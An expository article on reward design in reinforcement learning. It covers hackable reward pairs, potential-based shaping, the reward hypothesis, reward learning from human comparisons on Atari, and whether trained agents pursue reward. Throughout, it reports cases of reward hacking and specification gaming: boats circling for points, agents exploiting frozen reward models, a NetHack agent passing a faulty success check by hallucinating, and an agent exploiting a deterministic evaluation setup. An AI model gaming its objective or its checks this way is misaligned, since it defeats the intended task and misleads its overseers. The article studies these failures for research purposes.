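Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, that reward and the true goal form an unhackable pair. Only one room goes uncounted, so cleaning more of the counted rooms never means cleaning fewer rooms in total. But if the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning that one room to cleaning the other two.

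Giving a cleaning robot the same reward for every room can lead it to clean the wrong ones when some rooms matter more than others. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 per room is unhackable. But if the kitchen, the most valuable room, is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, and the robot still gets more reward for the other two. Clipping causes the same problem in Space Invaders when three low-scoring hits count for more than two high-scoring ones.

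Whether an Atari score passes this test depends on the intended task. If the goal is simply a high score, the score passes by definition. In Skiing, the score measures much the same thing as a real ski race. In Pong, the policy with the higher average points can be the one that wins fewer games. Keen's talk notes describe the extra points for higher targets in Breakout and Space Invaders as bad information. In Space Invaders, these points reward shooting aliens in the back rows, although those in front will land first.

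### Why nearly every pair is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return. Under these conditions, no reward can be simpler than the intended task and still always agree with it.

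Suppose, for example, that one policy in a racing game is best by both measures, averaging 100 points and finishing every race, and another is worst by both, with no points and no finishes. (If no policy were best by both, the pair would already be hackable, because switching from the best policy for finishing to the best for points would raise the score and lower the finish rate.) An agent that chooses between the best and worst policies at random before each race can get any result in between, such as an average of 65 points and a finish in 65% of races.

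A third policy might average 80 points and finish half its races. It would earn more points than the 65% mixture but finish less often, making points and finishes a hackable pair. To rule this out, a policy with 80% of the points would have to finish exactly 80% of its races, and likewise for every other policy, so points and finishes would rank policies identically.

This argument requires the agent to remember which policy it picked before the race. Skalse and colleagues also proved the result for agents without memory, which choose each action from the current situation alone. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

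$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. Imagine each policy as a point on a map whose coordinates are these frequencies. Policies with equal return lie on straight, parallel lines, like evenly spaced contours on a slope. If the lines for two rewards cross at an angle, one can always move in a direction that is uphill for one reward and downhill for the other.

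The result still holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

### What changes with fewer policies

With a limited choice of policies, two different rewards can agree. Suppose the agent in a boat race has only these three:

| Policy | Average points | Races finished |
|---|---|---|
| Slow lap | 100 | 70% |
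| Fast lap | 120 | 90% |
| Circling | 144 | 0% |

If the agent can choose only between the two laps, ranking them by points gives the same order as ranking them by finishes. Adding the circling policy, which resembles what OpenAI's boat did in CoastRunners, makes points and finishes a hackable pair.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every reward has a non-trivial second reward that ranks the policies differently but forms an unhackable pair with it. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. The theorem guarantees that such a second reward exists, but not that a particular game's score is one.

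They advise preventing reward hacking by restricting the available policies, limiting how hard the agent optimises, or using methods that don't optimise a reward at all. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the two disagree only about two terrible policies that no agent would ever learn, so hackability does not guarantee that hacking will happen.

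*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small experiment with a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells that didn't look dirty, while the true objective counted deliveries to the bin.

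Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. The policy that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor with no deliveries, while the one that used the bin averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. Because the scores were nearly equal, an agent trained on the sensor had no reason to take the longer route to the bin. A DQN agent trained on one fixed layout ended up covering two patches of dirt and delivering none.

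### Why Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn from points

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be very hard to learn from. Keen's talk notes point out that any Atari game becomes a hard exploration game if the agent gets its points only at the end of the game or when it loses a life. Moving all the points to the end changes neither the undiscounted return of each game nor the ranking of policies. But in a shooting game, the agent no longer gets a reward just after each successful shot, so it is much harder to work out which shots mattered.

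In Space Invaders, even random play usually hits several aliens per game, so a beginner has something to learn from.

Montezuma's Revenge gives a beginner no such help. The player explores an underground temple, and the first points come from a key in the opening room. The player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross to another ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb up to the key. Falling too far or touching the skull costs a life. The 2015 version of DQN scored zero.

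The difficulty grows very quickly with the number of steps. If reaching the key took 20 correct choices in a row, and random play got each one right half the time, the agent would succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, every reward is zero and the network can learn only from its own estimates. If those estimates are also zero, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so no action looks better than any other.

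Toromanoff and colleagues mention one way around this. Go-Explore, a 2019 agent, set a record on Montezuma's Revenge by training without any randomness in the game, so it could repeat a successful sequence of moves. Agent57's exploration bonuses were another way. The notes from Keen Technologies acknowledge this progress but say that agents would still have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to match people.

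People don't seem to depend on points the way reinforcement learning agents do. According to the notes, players rarely watch the score as it goes up, and in Yars' Revenge they can see it only between levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, a human player sees a key and a locked door and guesses that the key opens the door.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

*Reward shaping*, the obvious remedy for rare rewards, adds more of them along the way, but it can easily change the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell recall a simulated bicycle whose learning program got a reward for riding towards a target but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. They also mention a football-playing robot that got rewards for touching the ball and learned to vibrate next to it to touch it as often as possible.

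Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer first gives every situation $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which could express how close the agent is to the goal. Moving from $s$ to the next situation $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Their theorem shows that adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever potential the designer picks.

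The proof works by cancellation. For an episode that passes through the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

The term $\gamma\phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term except the last. What remains is

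$$\gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\phi(s_0)$ is left. In an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero as long as the potential is bounded. The extra rewards therefore change the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the potential could rise by 10 at each stage on the way to the key. Without discounting, the agent would gain 10 points for reaching the bottom of the first ladder and lose them for climbing back up. It would be rewarded for early progress but could make no net gain by going up and down.

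A bonus that keeps reappearing breaks this rule. In the earlier example of a loop that gives 1 point every 10 steps, circling forever earns about 9.5 points with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that starts from the same place and ignores the bonus earns none of these points. Potential-based rewards would add the same amount, $-\phi(s_0)$, in both cases, so no potential can produce such a bonus.

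To turn a reward for taking a reappearing item into a potential-based reward, the designer could set the potential to 1 when the item is gone and 0 when it is there. The agent would then gain about a point for taking the item and lose a point when it came back. Atari games don't deduct points like this, which is why an agent can profit from loops such as the one in Bank Heist.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward doesn't have this form, adding it changes the best policy in some environments. A game with reappearing bonuses can still have a sound score if the reward for progress is large enough to outweigh them, so the designer has to check each game separately.

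Potential-based shaping also can't correct a reward that was wrong to begin with. Osei used it to help the cleaning robot find its way, with a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt or to the bin, but this left the sensor's reward for hiding dirt unchanged.

### The reward hypothesis

Using a score as the only objective assumes that one number can express the goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and one of the researchers behind Physical Atari, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The hypothesis implies that a suitable number exists, but not that it is a particular game's score.

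*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, examines which tasks a *Markov reward* can express. Such a reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. The paper considers three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. For each, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. It also gives an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task in a finite environment or shows that none exists.

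For example, a robot starts in either room of a two-room building with equal probability, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. Its owner wants to know where to find it, so it should always settle in the same room wherever it starts, though it doesn't matter which room that is.

Let the reward be $a$ for staying in the left room, $b$ for moving from left to right, $c$ for moving from right to left, and $d$ for staying in the right room. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four deterministic policies have these expected returns:

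| Policy | Acceptable? | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the left room | Yes | $1.5a + 0.5c$ |
| Always go to the right room | Yes | $1.5d + 0.5b$ |
| Stay in the starting room | No | $a + d$ |
| Change rooms at every step | No | $b + c$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to

$$1.5\,(a + d) + 0.5\,(b + c)$$

which is 1.5 times the return for staying plus 0.5 times the return for changing rooms. If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, their sum would have to be larger than this. No values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can make that happen. Other discount factors below 1 change the weights but lead to the same contradiction.

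Skalse and colleagues analysed an environment with the same structure and discount factor. They found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four policies.

The owner can get around the problem by choosing a room. A reward for being on the left makes the robot always go left, which is acceptable. But the reward can't express that the right room would have been just as good, while staying wherever the robot started would not. That requirement compares what the robot does after starting on the left with what it does after starting on the right, and a reward applies to only one run at a time.

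### When one number is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when the hypothesis holds. They started from a designer's preferences between possible outcomes, including gambles, and proved that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

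- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two outcomes.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two outcomes with the same third outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

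A designer violates continuity if they would refuse any extra risk of losing a life, however small, no matter how many points were on offer. No finite penalty for losing a life can express this preference, because enough points would always outweigh it.

The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that without discounting, the value of an event doesn't depend on what follows. A designer might want the agent in Seaquest to rescue at least one diver but not care about any more. One certain rescue always satisfies this designer, while a coin toss between two rescues and none does so only half the time. The axiom requires the designer to be indifferent between these options because both bring one rescue on average. A reward of 1 per rescue also gives them the same expected reward.

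If the situation includes a record of whether the agent has already rescued a diver, the reward can be 1 for the first rescue and 0 for the rest. Adding the relevant history to the situation removes many apparent limits of Markov rewards, although it gives the agent more to keep track of.

### The case for several rewards

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that many decisions involve several objectives, and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. If the priorities change, an agent that has learned about the objectives separately can adjust, whereas one that has learned only their weighted sum may have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues also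 consider it risky to build very capable agents that maximise a single reward.

Limits on behaviour raise another difficulty. Suppose an agent can score 100 points by playing safely and losing no lives, or 300 points by playing riskily and losing one life. The designer wants as many points as possible but allows an average of at most half a life lost per game. The best solution is to play safely in half the games and riskily in the other half, for an average of 200 points.

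No fixed penalty for losing a life makes this mixture the single best policy. The agent should always take the risk if the penalty is below 200 points and never take it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 200 points, both ways of playing are worth 100 and so is every mixture of them, so the agent gains nothing by respecting the limit. Constrained reinforcement learning, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to optimising a reward, treats the limit as a separate condition.

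Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that someone still has to decide how many points a life is worth. If the designer knows the answer, a single number can include it, and if not, keeping points and lives separate only postpones the decision. This reply works when the designer is willing to trade lives for points at a fixed rate, but the limit of half a life per game isn't a trade-off of that kind.

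Atari scores rarely include such trade-offs, since lives usually matter only for the points they let the agent earn later. A designer who values lives for their own sake could express many such preferences with a different reward, but not with the game's score.

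## Can people specify a better objective than the score?

People have specified objectives that fit a task better than the game score, at least in individual games, but each method has its own faults. Some researchers fit a reward to human judgements of play. Others rewrite the score by hand, or derive a reward from a manual or a language model. Most experiments still rated the trained agents by their game score, so it is hard to tell whether the results are improvements.

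### Fitting a reward to human judgements

Someone who can't write a formula for good driving may still recognise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turns such judgements into a reward. While an agent learns, a person watches pairs of clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long in Atari, and picks the clip in which better things happen. The person can also call a tie or say that the clips can't be compared. A neural network called the *reward model* learns from these choices to give every situation a number, and the agent trains on those numbers instead of the score.

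A formula links the numbers to the choices. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model gives a probability of about 73% that the person picks clip 1. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked clip 1 and 1.31 if they picked clip 2. Training on a choice of clip 2 therefore lowers the predicted rewards in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

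People sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. The predicted chance that a person prefers either clip therefore never falls below 5%, which limits the penalty for a single answer to about 3.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can't determine that constant. In an ordinary Atari game, the constant would change how much the agent gains by surviving, but here the group hid lost lives and game overs from the agent, so training became one endless episode. In such an episode, a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

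The group hid these signals because they give away information about the task. For the same reason, it covered the score with a black rectangle, along with the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro.

### Results on seven games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on the seven games from the first DQN paper. In most runs, a program replaced the person and always preferred the clip with more points. With 3,300 of these simulated comparisons, the agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong. They took longer to come close on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout.

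The group also hired contractors, who made 5,500 comparisons per game. Their judgements worked about as well as the simulated ones or slightly worse, and were often only as useful as 40% fewer simulated ones. The Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of Q\*bert are hard to judge. In Enduro, however, training on human judgements led to a higher score than training on the score itself. An agent that drives at random seldom passes a car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

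In another experiment, the group trained an agent to keep level with the other traffic in Enduro, although the game's score rewards passing cars. Members of the group judged about 1,300 pairs of clips by whether the car kept level, and the agent learned to do this for a substantial part of the game. The evidence is videos and the group's description of them, but this is the clearest case in these experiments of people specifying a goal that the score doesn't capture.

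The method was cheap. The group estimated that one game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

The clips limit what people can specify with such a reward. The group told the contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of the lives left or the level reached. Its instructions listed jumping off the side in Q\*bert as very bad, which would have counted against the evolved network that jumped off to earn extra lives. But a judge can't tell from 1.7 seconds of play that an agent is taking the same bonus for the tenth time. Judges who followed these instructions could well have approved of the loops in Bank Heist and CoastRunners.

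### Adding an expert's games

Comparisons provide little help if the agent never does anything worth preferring. If both clips show the player dying on the way to the key in Montezuma's Revenge, a person has no reason to prefer either one. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore combined comparisons with recordings of an expert player. Their agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on a reward model fitted with the same formula. As in the 2017 experiments, the agent did not see the score, lost lives or game overs.

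The nine games were six of the earlier seven plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. The expert supplied 12 to 84 minutes of play for each game. The agents also learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of each agent's experience. Most of these comparisons again came from a program that read the score.

The table gives average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons. In these runs, the reward model also learned from pairs in which a clip of the expert was automatically ranked above a clip of the agent's early play. The last column gives the scores of an agent that used the same recordings but trained on the true score.

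| Game | Expert's recordings | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

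With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent outscored pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Without recordings, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Training on the learned reward led to a higher score than training on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, and to a lower score in the other games. Ibarz and colleagues point out that this comparison is uneven, since the agent in the last column received the score at every step.

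In Seaquest, the agent with the learned reward never learned to surface for air. An agent that runs out of air loses lives, and eventually the game ends, but this agent received no signal of either. The simulated judge did penalize the end of a game slightly, but the extra shooting time the agent gained by staying under water outweighed that penalty.

Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. If one clip is worth 10 points, the comparison gives the same result whether the other is worth 11 or 100, so the model can learn the difference only through comparisons with clips in between. In Seaquest, the model failed to capture how much more a full load of divers was worth than shooting enemies. Reward clipping also hides differences in size, but the designer knows in advance which differences it will hide.

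The learning algorithm also mattered. With comparisons alone, the DQN-based agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored 0, but it scored 3,000 in Beam Rider, compared with the 2017 agent's 10,000. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model was bad.

### When judges reward the wrong thing

The simulated judge preferred whichever clip had more points, so those runs tested how well a reward model can recover the score, not whether people can improve on it. When Ibarz and colleagues used human judges instead, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beam Rider.

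Simple mistakes explain part of the difference. The judges got between 5% and 10% of comparisons wrong, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The judges also had their own ideas of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

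Staying alive and hitting the ball are both sensible goals, but maximising them led to bad play, much as maximising points for targets did in CoastRunners. People who judge clips can therefore make the same kind of mistake as people who design a score.

### What happens when the feedback stops

The clearest cases of reward hacking occurred when the reward model stopped learning. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting model sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going endlessly.

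Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on fixed reward models taken from successful runs. Performance did not improve significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. As training went on, their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed.

A reward model is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training clips. A new agent reaches other situations, and training steers it towards any that the model overrates. Even small timing errors can let an agent exploit the model. If the model gave a reward when the player was about to touch a key, rather than when the player took it, an agent would earn that reward repeatedly by hovering in front of the key. Ibarz's group found that the model's predictions matched the score less closely over 25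 steps than over 1,000, and attributed the exploits to imprecise timing.

If the comparisons continue during training, the judge soon sees clips of an exploit and marks them down, which corrects the reward model. The group saw lasting exploitation only when the model was fixed, and concludes that continuing feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari. But most of its evidence comes from a simulated judge that reads the true score, so no exploit could fool it. Human judges also gave feedback throughout training, and the model still learned to reward dropping the ball.

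### Checking what a reward model has learned

A poor score can come from a bad reward model or from an agent that learned badly, so it helps to examine the reward model directly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this for Breakout and Seaquest in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained networks to predict the reward from the screen, using the true reward instead of human judgements as the training target. They then blurred one part of the image at a time and measured how much the prediction changed.

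The reward prediction depended most on the ball in Breakout and most consistently on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates its display at the moment the reward arrives, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without reading them or recognising a shark. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help with the prediction.

When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became noisy. They recommend hiding the score in all tests of reward learning on Atari, as the preference experiments had already done. They also trained agents with PPO for 10 million steps:

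| Game | Score display | Agent with true reward | Agent with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display lowered the score of the Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward from 712 to 540. The agent trained on the true reward lost even more, although it didn't use the reward model. The learned-reward agent scored 41% as much as the true-reward agent with the display and 58% as much without it. In Breakout, where the predictions looked right, the figures were 39% and 35%. The table gives no error ranges, so small differences may be due to chance, but it shows no sign that the noisy predictions made the agent worse.

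Michaud and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a small grid world where an agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. Their reward model learned to predict 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which is correct when there is only one goal block. Agents trained on this model did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goals. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the model would go to that object.

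### Splitting the reward in Ms. Pac-Man

A designer who knows a game well can also change its score directly. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, divided the reward in Ms. Pac-Man into separate parts for each pellet, fruit and ghost. They also added a reward of −1,000 for touching a dangerous ghost, which costs a life but no points. A separate learner estimates the value $Q_k$ of each part, and the agent adds up the estimates to choose an action:

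$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

Each learner's problem is easy because the value of one pellet depends mainly on where Ms. Pac-Man is. That leaves about a thousand situations to learn, instead of roughly $10^{77}$ for the whole screen.

The rewards of the parts add up to the whole reward, but the values of the parts may not add up to the whole value. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can wait at a junction with three corridors, each with a 10-point pellet two steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each learner estimates the value of going straight to its own pellet after the next move. If she waits, each pellet is worth 8.1, for a total of 24.3. If she moves towards one of them, that pellet is worth 9 and the others 7.29 each, for a total of 23.58. Waiting has the higher total at every step, so she would wait forever and eat nothing.

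In Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues avoided this problem by having every learner estimate the value of each next move assuming random play afterwards. These values add up correctly. The agent then picks the best next move under that assumption, which the group found worked surprisingly well in many navigation tasks.

Their agent averaged 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for the human reference and 6,673 for the best earlier agent. A3C, a standard learning method, scored 2,423 points when given similar information about the objects, so better input doesn't explain the result. The ghost penalty and other built-in knowledge may account for some of the gain, because the comparison with A3C doesn't separate their effect from that of the split.

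The ghost penalty also caused an early version of the agent to get worse after reaching about 10,000 points. When only a few pellets were left, the penalty outweighed the points still available, so the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. The group solved this by scaling the values of all the point-scoring parts together to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty to −10.

In a final experiment, van Seijen and colleagues deliberately exploited a weakness in how researchers test agents. They had the agent record any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life and replay it when the same level came up again. This worked because the emulator is deterministic and the game always starts the same way. The agent reached 999,990 points, the most the counter can show, compared with a human record of 266,330.

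### Writing a new reward by hand

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presented software that alters Atari games by overwriting the console's memory and lets users replace the reward with a short program of their own. In Skiing, for example, the agent can get 100 points for each gate it passes and nothing otherwise, so it no longer waits until the end of the run for its first reward.

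This reward leaves out time, which matters most in a ski race. Without discounting, a slow run through all the gates earns as much as a fast one. Discounting happens to fix this, because it makes earlier positive rewards worth more. It had the opposite effect on the original negative reward.

In Kangaroo, a user can lower the reward for punching monkeys and raise the reward for reaching the joey. Delfosse and colleagues justify this by reporting that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the manual. The figure seems to compare agents in the ordinary game with agents in a version that has no monkeys and often starts them on a higher floor.

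Their results for human players suggest that climbing can earn many more points than that. With monkeys and coconuts removed, people averaged 12,200 points in five-minute tests, more than six times the 1,838 that PPO agents earned in the ordinary game. Climbing is easier without enemies, and people averaged only 2,344 points when enemies were present. But if a skilled player can earn that many points by climbing, the score may need less correction than the group's figure implies.

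### Rewards from manuals and language models

Delfosse and colleagues also had ChatGPT 3.5 write a reward for Seaquest that was meant to encourage rescuing divers over shooting. The prompt described the game and its objects but left out the objects related to the score. The program gives 0.1 for picking up a diver and 0.05 for hitting an enemy, and subtracts small amounts for collisions, hits from enemies and low oxygen. Hitting two enemies therefore earns as much as picking up one diver, although the aim was a more peaceful agent. The program gives nothing for bringing divers to the surface. PPO agents learned to increase this reward, but that doesn't show that they became more peaceful.

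*Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) uses the manuals that came with the games. One part of its system extracts relevant passages from a manual, and another uses them to assign extra rewards to events it detects in the game. A manual describes the game as its makers intended it, which a score may not do, but the system can reward only events it can detect.

*Motif* (2023) replaces the human judge with a language model. Llama 2 70B compares pairs of text messages from NetHack, and a reward model learns from its choices. Llama ranks a message about a staircase above "It's solid stone", because stairs suggest progress. Not every language model would be suitable, since the older FLAN-T5 XXL described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

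Dharna and colleagues describe a Motif agent trained to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the NetHack dungeon. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, which no earlier agent had managed. The researchers then discovered that it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. During a hallucination, the game displays monsters as other monsters chosen at random. When one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete.

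The error was in the software's test for reaching the Oracle, not in the reward from the language model. Motif's developers suspected that their reward had helped the agent explore better and find parts of the game that earlier agents had missed. Adding a useful reward can therefore expose an existing fault in the objective.

Training on human recordings doesn't prevent such faults either. Dharna and colleagues also describe a Minecraft agent that OpenAI first trained to imitate people in online videos and then rewarded for obtaining items. The agent found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. It earned the reward for the item but could not use it, so it never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe.

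### When the plain score is the better choice

The alternatives need different things from people and fail in different ways:

| Objective | What people supply for each game | Failures in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | Code that reads the score | Can reward something other than the intended task |
| Reward learned from comparisons | Hours of judgements, and expert recordings for hard games | Errors in the model that agents exploit, and misleading judgements |
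| Score split into parts | Detailed knowledge of the game | A penalty that kept the agent from finishing levels |
| Reward written by a person or language model | Memory addresses or a list of objects, and a program or prompt | Leaves out part of the task or rewards unwanted behaviour |
| Extra reward from a manual or a language model's judgements | A manual, or text from the game | Better exploration led to a fault in the task's own reward |

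The score is usually the better choice for comparing learning algorithms because anyone can check it, its rules stay the same during training, and it doesn't depend on who judged the clips. It is also hard to improve on in games such as Pong, where scoring points is largely the intended task and human judgements made the agent worse.

When an agent misses points it could have scored, as in Bank Heist, better exploration or potential-based shaping can help without changing the objective, so replacing the objective is the wrong fix.

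Replacing the score makes sense when people want something it doesn't reward, such as finishing the race in CoastRunners or driving level with traffic in Enduro. For CoastRunners, a reward for crossing the finish line may be enough. Driving level with traffic is harder to put into a formula but easy to recognise, so human comparisons are worth the effort in cases like this.

The score can remain useful as a check even when agents are trained on a different objective. Ibarz's group could see that agents were exploiting the fixed reward models because the game score fell as the predicted reward rose. In a task with no score, someone would have had to notice the exploitation by watching the agents play.

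## Does an agent trained or told to maximise the score pursue the score?

An agent can earn a high score without pursuing it, and most Atari experiments can't show whether a trained agent is pursuing the score. Training favours behaviour that brings points, but the resulting policy may follow something that merely coincided with points during training, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. Researchers can tell language models what to aim for, and the models often write that they are trying to score, but on a given game they usually score less than agents trained only on that game.

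### Selection, performance and pursuit

Dharna and colleagues describe maximising the reward function as an agent's explicit objective, as many researchers do. That description can stand for three different claims:

- *Selection*: the learning algorithm changes the policy in ways that tend to raise the score.
- *Performance*: the trained policy earns a high score.
- *Pursuit*: the policy represents the score and picks actions because it expects them to raise it.

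Training an agent to maximise the score doesn't guarantee that it will score well. DQN was trained to earn points in Montezuma's Revenge, as in every other game, but it scored zero. A program can also score points without pursuing them. Weng's personal blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) describes a program that scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge by playing back 86 preset groups of moves. The program hardly responds to the screen, so it would make much the same moves if the game stopped awarding points.

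DQN shows that an agent can be selected for high scores and achieve them without pursuing the score. Rewards change the network's weights only during training. Researchers then freeze the weights to evaluate the agent, which no longer receives rewards. If someone then changed Space Invaders so that each hit subtracted points, the frozen agent would keep shooting. If learning resumed, the negative rewards would lower its estimates of the value of firing, and it would eventually stop.

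A frozen DQN agent arguably still pursues the reward it predicts, even if its predictions are out of date, because it picks actions by its estimates of future reward. The argument is stronger for MuZero, which uses a learned model to predict the rewards of possible moves before it chooses one. It is weaker for PPO, which also learns to estimate its return but uses that estimate only during training. Agents with the same score can therefore differ in how much any prediction of reward affects their play.

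Even in DQN, the estimate is called a prediction of reward because of how researchers trained it, and it may respond to something other than reward. For example, a network could output high values whenever its paddle is level with the opponent's, and in ordinary Pong those values might match the true returns well.

### Three positions on reward

*Reward is Enough*, by Silver and his co-authors, gives reward the largest role. It uses a squirrel to illustrate how maximising reward could produce intelligence. To get as much food as possible, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels.

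*Reward is Enough* assumes a rich environment and a learning method powerful enough to find good policies in it. It doesn't claim that any existing algorithm will do so in a practical amount of time. It is also mainly about abilities. A policy trained on reward could acquire sight, memory and social skill without ever representing the reward, so *Reward is Enough* could be right that reward selects for these abilities without settling whether the trained agent pursues reward.

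In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against expecting a trained agent to pursue reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If "there is an alien above me, so I fire" comes before a reward, training makes that step more likely next time. This process does not require the agent to think about reward. An agent would come to care about reward itself only if thoughts about reward arose during training and led to rewarded actions, and Turner saw no good reason to expect them to displace simpler thoughts about aliens.

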